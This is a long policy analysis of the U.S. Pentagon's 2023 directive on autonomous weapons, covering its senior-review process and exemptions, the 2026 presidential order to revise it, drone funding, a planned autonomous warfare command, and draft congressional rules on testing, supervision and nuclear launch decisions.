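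Hegseth ordered seven projects. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also wants the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each one.

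The strategy treats testing partly as an obstacle. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers", and he created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The Directive is Pentagon policy rather than law, so the board might claim the power to waive parts of it. However, the strategy doesn't mention the Directive, and the Directive leaves waivers of senior review to the deputy secretary. Project leaders must report on the speed of deployment, and the Pentagon will measure how much the systems are used and how they affect missions. Hegseth did not explicitly ask for a count of mistaken targets. Staff who must answer for speed every month, but for errors only when something goes badly wrong, will tend to favor speed.

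### Money for drones

The Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested about $55 billion, roughly 240 times as much. At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired it, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the Directive "was not designed to contemplate". Michael agreed that the Directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and said policy should recognize different levels of risk.

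Congress has offered far less than the administration wants. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would add $3 billion, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. Either amount would still be several times the 2026 figure, but neither bill is law.

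The administration hoped to get most of the money through a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The request included $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill* quotes a statement from Senator Mitch McConnell that it was "safe to conclude" no such bill would pass. Michael has said that without the money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

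The objection in Congress is largely to one-time funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that manufacturers won't expand their factories without steady yearly orders. It adds that the government had committed only half of the defense money in an earlier reconciliation package almost a year after Congress passed it. Billions more would not necessarily have gotten drones to soldiers any sooner.

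### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants a new four-star command to consolidate drone work now scattered across the services. Project Agincourt, the team planning the command, intends to bring military operators together with manufacturers and move spending decisions closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth said that no single type of drone wins wars and that the lesson from Ukraine was to build a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". If he is right, updating drones quickly matters as much as having many of them, and testers will have to keep up with the updates.

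The command does not exist yet. The president can create one and notify Congress afterwards, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth described may require a new law, according to The National Law Review. The project's leaders plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They wrote in a November memo, which Vincent obtained, that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

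Support in Congress is uneven. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA would authorize a similar command, but the head of the House committee has signaled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The start-up money is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, told reporters that a new command would duplicate work done elsewhere, Common Dreams reports in *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*. If so, the command could slow the drone work it is meant to speed up.

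The Senate draft would also give the command authority over operational testing. People who know how drones are used in combat could design more realistic tests, but they would lack the independence of the Pentagon's testing office.

### Does review slow fielding?

Senior review is unlikely to have directly held up any weapon in the Directive's first decade, because apparently none went through it. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not required a review of any weapon, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Michael Horowitz, who was then in charge of the policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

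The prospect of review could still have slowed the development of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the review process as "incredibly rigorous" and notes that many people misunderstood the policy. A program manager who wrongly believed that the Pentagon banned autonomous weapons, or who dreaded the paperwork, might have kept an operator in the design or never proposed the weapon. Nobody has published a count of such cases, and there are few records of abandoned ideas.

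The 2023 update to the Directive should have reduced that problem. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group, and imposed no major new limits. War on the Rocks adds that the Directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and that its evaluation rules largely match what weapons developers should already be doing. Exempting a drone from the Directive would therefore save little time unless the Pentagon also dropped the ordinary testing requirements.

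Other approvals do cause delay. Hicks and Sherman describe offices that could each block a program but could not push one through alone. They report that a Pentagon effort to remove such obstacles sped up selected programs by an average of two to four years. But leaders achieved this largely by getting the offices to work together. The same method could speed up a weapons review if testers, lawyers and policy staff joined a program early instead of receiving a finished drone.

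Since 2023 outsiders have had almost no data on the Pentagon's weapon reviews. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. But the Pentagon could publish the number of reviews and the length of each without naming the weapons. A typical review of three weeks would be a minor delay compared with a budget that arrived six months late, while one that took a year would give a drone maker that updates its software every month a serious reason to complain.

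## How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The Pentagon discloses almost nothing about individual weapon reviews, but the rules for them are public. Contrary to what many people believe, the rules don't ban autonomous weapons or always require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS pointed out before the rules were reissued in 2023 that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text doesn't use it either. A developer can propose any autonomous weapon that the law of war allows, but the weapon needs senior review unless it qualifies for an exemption.

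Officials add to the confusion when they describe current practice as if it were a rule. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. The Directive contains no such limit, although Just Security reads it as not currently authorizing any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Top officials could approve such a weapon at any time, and the Directive would not require them to announce it.

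### What the Directive covers and leaves out

The Department of Defense applies the Directive to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons at every stage from design to combat, whether or not they are lethal. It leaves out seven things:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example with a laser or a wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
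- autonomous systems that are not weapons

Some of these exclusions are easy to understand. An ordinary artillery shell, for example, doesn't select a target. Excluding mines is stranger, because a mine attacks whatever sets it off without anyone choosing the victim. Under the cyber exclusion, software that chooses and attacks computer networks by itself wouldn't need senior review. The Directive also doesn't cover a surveillance drone that finds targets for other weapons until someone arms the drone.

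### Design and testing duties

All weapons the Directive covers, including those exempt from senior review, must meet its design and testing standards. The design must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intend, or else break off or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to break off. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off.

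The Directive requires designers to minimize failures, but it defines this only as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The weapon must still carry out its mission, so designers cannot eliminate the risk by making one that never attacks. The Directive does not specify an acceptable level or say, for example, whether 300 trials without a failure are enough. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and leaves the numbers to that office.

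Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers also have to look for unanticipated behavior and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. If developers change the weapon after its first operational tests, further tests must show that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The Directive requires AI testing but mostly leaves the methods to other guidance, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is partly right in claiming that the Directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

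These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so a service can't avoid them by choosing a faster route. But the Pentagon's independent test office evaluates only the weapons on its oversight list, which has shrunk. For the rest, the service that wants the weapon mostly judges its own tests.

### Who approves a weapon

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times, but the third official changes.

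| Stage | Third official | What the officials must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for research and engineering | The design allows human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Realistic tests have assessed the weapon; operators have adequate training; someone will monitor changes in its use and surroundings; the legal review is complete |

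The first review is mainly about plans and the second about results. A working group supports both. It includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff, and can advise a developer who asks whether a weapon needs review.

The first approval comes fairly late because formal development of a large program begins after engineers have matured the technology, and that of other programs begins after a preliminary design review. Researchers can therefore build and test an autonomous weapon before any senior official has to approve it. The second approval is harder to avoid because fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including as a prototype. Swarm Forge, the project that pairs elite units with technology companies, could try a new weapon in an exercise without the second approval but would need it before using the weapon in war.

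A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made may need only the second approval. The Directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the department will develop and then field, but a finished commercial product skips the development step. Officials would then first see the weapon when its design was complete and changes were most expensive.

### The four exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review.

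1. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. They may select only equipment as targets, not people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations are exempt on the same condition.
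4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt. A jammer that disables drones is one example.

The first exemption is broad. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones whose operators selected the final target groups on a screen. According to Just Security, the drones could then continue without a radio signal, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate by themselves. They would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definition because people chose the target groups.

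Some homing missiles that find their target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous. The crew must launch the missile in a way that will "maximize the probability" that its sensor detects only the targets they selected. The Directive doesn't specify how high that probability must be.

The third exemption can cover weapons whose use could escalate a conflict. In the earlier example of a battle near a disputed reef, an uncrewed American boat shot down a Chinese drone that had lost its radio link. If an operator was supervising the boat, this exemption could have allowed its weapon to go to sea without senior review, because the weapon was defending an uncrewed vessel against a piece of equipment. The exemptions depend on what a weapon defends and attacks and whether someone can stop it, regardless of how a rival might respond.

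### Modified weapons and urgent waivers

Approval covers a weapon only as the officials reviewed it. A new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires review. A regional commander needs approval to make that change during a war, or to use an exempt weapon in a way that the exemptions don't cover.

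A munition approved for attacking tanks in a desert clearly needs another review before it attacks trucks in a town. It is harder to decide when frequent software updates require one. Twelve monthly updates could each be minor but together produce a very different weapon, and the Directive doesn't explain how to assess their combined effect.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four officials involved in approvals requests a waiver. The waiver does not cover the design and testing duties or the legal review that each service must conduct. The power is still broad because the Directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require officials to review the weapon after the emergency. Congress has, however, required the Pentagon to report waivers.

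### Three systems under the Directive

A ship's gun, a munition that hunts vehicles and a program that recommends targets get very different treatment.

| Question | Supervised gun on a crewed ship | Munition that picks vehicles by itself | Target-recommendation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a weapon? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it select and attack a target by itself? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the Directive's design and testing duties apply? | Yes | Yes | No |
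| Is it exempt from senior review? | Yes, as defense of a crewed ship | No | It is outside the Directive |
| How many senior reviews does it need? | None | Two | None |

Suppose the Navy wants a new autonomous gun to shoot down missiles. A sailor can stop the gun, it targets only equipment, and it protects a crew from attacks that arrive too fast for people to handle. Once the Navy has tested the gun and documented why it is exempt from senior review, it can proceed.

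There are good reasons for this exemption, since navies have decades of experience with such guns and a slow response could sink the ship. But it doesn't show that these weapons are safe. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably also have been exempt. With crews launching the missiles, they were semi-autonomous, and in automatic mode they would have been supervised defenses of bases and troops. (The Directive doesn't explain how to treat an aircraft, which is equipment with a person inside.)

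Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches ten square kilometers and attacks any armored vehicle it finds. "Armored vehicle" is a class of target, so nobody has selected the particular vehicle. Because the drone also uses lethal force and isn't defending anything, it needs two reviews, and the Army can't develop or field it if the officials refuse.

The Army could keep the same airframe, camera and classifier and avoid both reviews by requiring an operator to approve each vehicle as a target. That would be an important change in how the drone works if the operator had enough time and information to make a real decision, but the Directive sets no minimum time for looking at a target. The Army would lose the exemption if it added a second mode that let the drone keep hunting when an enemy jammed its link, because a weapon with both modes needs review.

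Software that only recommends targets, as Maven does, is largely outside the Directive because it isn't a weapon, so it doesn't have to meet the design and testing standards. But if a weapon's own software finds possible targets and shows them to its operator, it has to meet those standards because it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

The school strike in Minab shows what the Directive leaves out. The Tomahawk missiles, which it covers, seem to have hit the place that planners chose. The Directive did not cover the outdated record or the software that passed it on, because neither was a weapon, so even perfect compliance might not have prevented the strike.

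### Softer rules for targeting software

Other rules still apply to targeting software, including the law of war and the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI. Six tenets in that guidance, from a 2021 memo, call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they are weaker than a directive. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who led a GAO review of the Pentagon's AI projects, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

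GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Ten of more than 300 projects is too small a sample to estimate how common these gaps are.

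Unfinished work on responsible AI also weakens the review of autonomous weapons. If a weapon uses AI, the senior officials must verify that it is consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in that strategy were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In February, the division responsible had filled only three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

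According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine states that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

### An undefined standard

Senior reviewers mainly ask whether a weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment, but the Directive gives them no way to measure this. The government left the standard flexible so that it could vary between weapons and settings.

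That is a reasonable argument against one rule for all weapons, since a commander who sends a munition after warships in an empty stretch of ocean needs less information than one who sends it after trucks in a city. It is a weaker argument against defining the appropriate level of human judgment for each weapon once its use is known. Reviewers could write down what the commander must know before launch, how long the weapon may search, and when it must request approval again, which would give later reviewers precedents to follow. If the Pentagon already keeps such records, it hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether "appropriate" has a consistent meaning.

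### What outsiders cannot see

When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 Directive, it said it was committed to being "a transparent global leader" on military autonomy and AI, but DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* calls the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive and to which weapons. According to Just Security, Project Whiplash, an effort to create armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually become fully autonomous. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon has not disclosed whether it has reviewed the project.

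Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of an approved weapon could help an enemy build decoys. Publishing the number of reviews, refusals and waivers would reveal much less.

The number of exemptions could be even more informative. The Directive calls for programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But it doesn't require them to send that document to the senior reviewers, and the working group advises only when someone asks. If a program office wrongly classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, the officials who should review it may never learn of it. The Pentagon apparently held no senior reviews in the Directive's first decade. This could mean that developers proposed no weapons that needed one, or applied the exemptions too broadly. An independent auditor could check by examining a sample of the exemption documents.

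### Rules that the executive can rewrite alone

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter issued the first version of the Directive in 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version. The executive branch can issue a new text without anyone else's agreement.

This allowed the Pentagon to clarify the review process in 2023 without waiting for Congress, but an administration can remove a safeguard just as quickly.

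Pentagon rules on weapons reviews can change within weeks. Defense Secretary Hegseth issued rules for counter-drone weapons in late September 2026 and signed a corrected version dated 5 November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction removed a line about coordinating a pre-fielding review with help from a particular Pentagon lawyer. Completed legal reviews still go to the general counsel's office. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

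Under the November memo, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Vincent describes no similar record for requests approved too quickly. The memo covers counter-drone defenses, many of which would be exempt from senior review anyway. A similar rule for offensive weapons would put more pressure on reviewers, whose refusals may be the last chance to stop a faulty design.

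### The order to update the Directive

President Trump's order to revise the Directive is one sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June 2026, which made the update due on about 3 September, and it requires a review every year after that. The new text has to account for rapid progress in AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's four pillars:

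- **Adoption:** agencies should find missions where AI can help and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".
- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to its intended use.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing, and suppliers must not be able to switch it off.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders are responsible for meeting these obligations.

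Officials could cite the pillars to justify a stricter Directive or a looser one. An official who wanted to drop one of the two senior reviews could call it an unnecessary barrier, while another who wanted to keep both could point to the demand for controllable AI. The order doesn't mention senior review or its exemptions, and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The accountability pillar is about civil liberties and doesn't mention mistaken strikes.

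The administration issued the memorandum mainly to speed up the adoption of AI. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had slowed it with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He also argued that AI can protect American troops and reduce harm to civilians by making strikes more precise. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the Biden administration's memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

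These reasons support adopting AI in general more than they support loosening this Directive, since there is no public evidence that senior review has delayed a weapon. Emil Michael's point that the policy should recognize different levels of risk is more relevant to the Directive. The exemptions already distinguish roughly between levels of risk, but a munition that attacks warships far from any civilian shipping needs the same approvals as one that attacks trucks in a city. A revised Directive could reasonably treat them differently.

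As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon had not issued the update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It could have finished one without releasing it. The Pentagon has not published the April targeting doctrine, though it isn't classified, and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex. Until the Pentagon publishes a new version, companies designing weapons and members of Congress overseeing them can rely only on the 2023 text.

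The planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives the Pentagon a practical reason to revise the Directive. The 2023 text requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit their weapons for review, but that list doesn't include a new combatant command that buys its own weapons. According to Vincent, Project Agincourt planned to talk to Congress by the end of December about buying powers for the command. The Directive's general rules would apply to the command, as they do to the whole department.

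The yearly review is also a real change. In 2023 the department cited its requirement to reissue directives within certain periods, but the Directive had still gone a decade between major versions. Annual revision would help the rules keep up with AI, but a weapon that takes three years to develop could pass its first review under one set of rules and its second under another.

### Objections to a rapid rewrite

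Reactions to the memorandum came before anyone could read a new Directive, so they are mostly predictions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected to the whole memorandum, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the promises on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

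In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, doubted that the Pentagon could properly analyze the risks of a new Directive in 90 days (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary who understood this would have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

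This argument is serious even for someone who cares only about winning. American forces would depend on allied bases in a war over Taiwan, and an enemy who can fool a classifier with a decoy might be able to direct an attack towards an ally's ship. Gallego's letter doesn't cite a case of an adversary doing this, and he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger.

He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. They included whether the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. He also asked how the new Directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The 2023 version leaves out most software that makes such recommendations, so keeping the old text would do little to address that concern.

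### Proposals for the new text

Just Security proposes that the Pentagon keep the Directive's basic structure and clarify two points. The first is how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" before a semi-autonomous weapon may attack it. The existing text is stricter than the proposal suggests, because it expressly rules out a general class of targets. But it leaves unclear how long a group counts as the same group, as in the earlier case of the tank formation that scattered before the drones arrived.

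The rule on time and area partly addresses this problem. Drones that can't complete the attack as the commander intended must stop or request more input. The Pentagon could extend that rule by making the commander's choice of targets expire after a set time, or once the targets move beyond a set distance. A short limit would keep that choice meaningful, but an enemy could then escape by scattering and jamming the radio link.

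The other question is how the Directive should treat AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has announced a network of such agents for commanders and promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fall under the Directive's current definitions.

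Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS propose counting the software that commands drones as an autonomous weapon. They argue that this is consistent with the Directive, which defines autonomous weapons by what they can do without an operator, not by their physical form. Without the change, the Pentagon might approve a drone as semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets an operator has selected, then connect it to software that selects the targets instead. Reviewers could try to treat the drone and the software as one weapon under the existing text, but a clear definition would leave less room for argument.

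Bondar and Mande's definition would probably leave out today's Maven, but they also write that the Directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include Maven, and perhaps an agent that decides which unit gets ammunition. Sending every such program to three top officials twice would overwhelm the reviewers and slow the adoption that Bondar and Mande want to speed up. A narrower change could apply the Directive's design and testing requirements to target-recommendation software and reserve senior review for software that can order an attack by itself.

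## What Congress and suppliers can require

The Pentagon could rewrite even an improved Directive a year later. A law stays in force until Congress changes it, so people who want lasting limits on autonomous weapons have turned to the yearly defense bill. Suppliers can set limits too, by refusing to sell their software for certain uses. Anthropic tried this with its model Claude in early 2026, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

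### Reporting duties already in law

Congress has so far mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes three reporting requirements, each from a different NDAA. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the Directive and explain the reasons for it. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year through 2029. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of any waiver issued under the Directive.

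These reporting requirements can't block a weapon. The Pentagon doesn't have to wait for Congress to respond, and the reports go to committees, which may not publish them. Still, a member who learns of a waiver can call a hearing or try to cut the weapon's funding. The reports may also miss any drone that a program office wrongly classifies as semi-autonomous, since it would need neither senior approval nor a waiver.

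### The Senate committee's draft rules

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft NDAA for fiscal 2027, S.4784, that would go much further than the reporting duties. The draft would turn much of the Directive into law and add to it, but it would not ban autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

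The draft keeps the Directive's wording on human judgment. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the design must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Neither phrase clearly requires a person to approve each target.

The draft is more specific about supervision, requiring that a weapon allow operators to supervise it, include a way to intervene or end an attack, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. A ship's gun with a sailor beside it can easily meet these requirements. A drone built to keep working when an enemy jams its link may not, because operators can't stop it while the link is down. Such a drone could qualify if the controls only have to work when the link does. But if an operator must be able to step in at any moment, the law would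 rule out much of what the Pentagon wants to buy, along with older weapons such as the Harpy. The committee's general enthusiasm suggests the looser reading. It would be safer to settle the point in the text, for instance by limiting how long a drone may keep searching for targets after it loses contact.

Weapons would also have to keep records of target selection data and logic. For a drone, that could mean the camera image, the label the classifier gave it, the score, the threshold and the software version. Investigators would need these records to work out what happened at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its records unless it transmits them first, which jamming may prevent. A neural network's "logic" is also hard to record in a form people can follow, so the records may show what the software chose but not why.

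The draft requires compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy. Including Pentagon policy gives the Directive some statutory backing, but only as long as the Pentagon keeps it.

The draft's most important change may be to write the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no law imposes. If the law required the review, the board could not waive it and a new Directive could not drop it. But if Congress copies the current exemptions unchanged, the review's weaknesses, such as the vague line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, will become much harder to fix.

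The Pentagon's operational testing office, already short of staff and facing a large budget cut, would have to check that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. Congress can assign the office more work in an authorization bill, but it has to fund that work in a separate appropriations bill.

The draft also creates the repository for failures and near misses, and it categorically bans using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. Like the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, the draft's ban does not cover the earlier steps of warning and advice.

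### How the other bills compare

The committee's language largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the base text, which is some evidence that such rules can win support from both parties. Other Democrats had introduced their own bills. The House bill takes a narrower approach to AI failures and pairs it with a plan to deploy AI faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

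| Bill | Oversight it would add | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee NDAA (S.4784) | Rules on design, testing and records; senior review in law; incident repository; ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Encourages wider use of autonomous weapons |
| House NDAA (H.R.8800) | Program to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Adds a framework for deploying AI models quickly |
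| Gillibrand | Ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons | Goes a step beyond the Senate committee's nuclear ban |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Rules that the Senate committee adopted in substantial part | More specific than the committee on domestic surveillance |
| Schiff; Slotkin (separate bills) | Rules on military AI, with protections against domestic surveillance | More specific than the committee on surveillance |

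Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would affect the advice a president receives, because choosing targets is part of drawing up nuclear options. It would not necessarily affect warning software, the kind of software that caused the false alarm of 1983.

The House program and the Senate repository overlap, so some version of them probably has the best chance of becoming law. The House program covers AI across the department, from development to operation, so it should include target-recommendation software, which the Directive mostly leaves out. It is less certain that staff would have reported anything about the Minab school, since no public evidence shows that the software malfunctioned.

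### Where the defense bill stands

The House passed its bill on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The Senate has not debated its own bill. On 14 July, a motion to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Senate Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited two reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons, the military action against Iran and the size of the budget.

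As of mid-November, staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise that Congress could pass before the end of the year. If Congress doesn't pass one, both bills expire on 3 January 2027. So do the separate bills, including the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Representatives Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs introduced in the House.

People who want stronger rules could still get them after expiry, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Jack Reed, whose bill the Senate committee largely adopted, is in line to chair that committee. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair its House counterpart, has made oversight of the Pentagon his party's first priority on the committee and wants senior officials to testify publicly more often.

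The new majorities could write stricter rules, but they would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. If everyone votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By 12 November Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with their independent allies, at least 55 in the Senate, so they would need up to 35 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. A president is more reluctant to veto the NDAA than a separate bill on autonomous weapons, because the NDAA also covers military pay and hundreds of other provisions. That is a good reason to put the rules in the NDAA, even if the wait is longer.

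### How Congress could enforce the rules

A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. Congress requires the civilian-protection center, but its staff has still been cut. Courts are unlikely to enforce such duties. A civilian in a war zone or an advocacy group in Washington would struggle to show an American court that they have the right to sue over a missing weapons test. Judges are also reluctant to interfere with the military during a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. It weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department gets AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

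Congress has more power when it attaches a condition to money. The stopgap funding law in force until 11 December bars the Pentagon from starting new programs or raising production above last year's rate, and Greenberg Traurig notes that programs due to begin in fiscal 2027 generally can't start. Congress didn't design these limits as a safety measure, and they delay good weapons as well as bad ones, but they show how a targeted condition could work. Congress could bar spending to field any autonomous weapon until the defense secretary certifies that it has passed senior review. An official who knowingly broke that condition could face much more serious consequences than one who sent a report late.

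### Objections to writing the rules into law

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's complaint about "micro-level regulation" is stronger against some clauses than others. A strict rule on manual control could keep a weapon out of service, whereas a duty to record incidents only takes staff time. Congress can amend the NDAA every year, so in principle it could correct a bad rule quickly, but a deadlock like the one in 2026 could leave an outdated drone rule in place for a year while senators argue about Iran.

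Congress could get around this by requiring reviewers to set written limits for each weapon and report them to the committees, while leaving the numbers to the Pentagon. The Pentagon could then revise the limits without a new law, but it would have to report the changes. If Congress also kept the deputy secretary's power to waive review in urgent cases, the military could still respond to an emergency.

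The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to raise and fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. Laws on which weapons the Pentagon may buy, and what testing must come first, seem well within that power, though some people object that they would intrude on the president's authority. Congress already requires realistic testing before most major weapons go into full production. A law telling a commander which targets to attack during a battle would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

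The nuclear clause mostly protects presidential authority by keeping a machine from making a decision that belongs to the president. It would also stop a president from arranging for software to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Supporters of deterrence might regret losing that option, but an automatic system could also start a nuclear war over a false alarm, with nobody like Petrov to doubt the warning.

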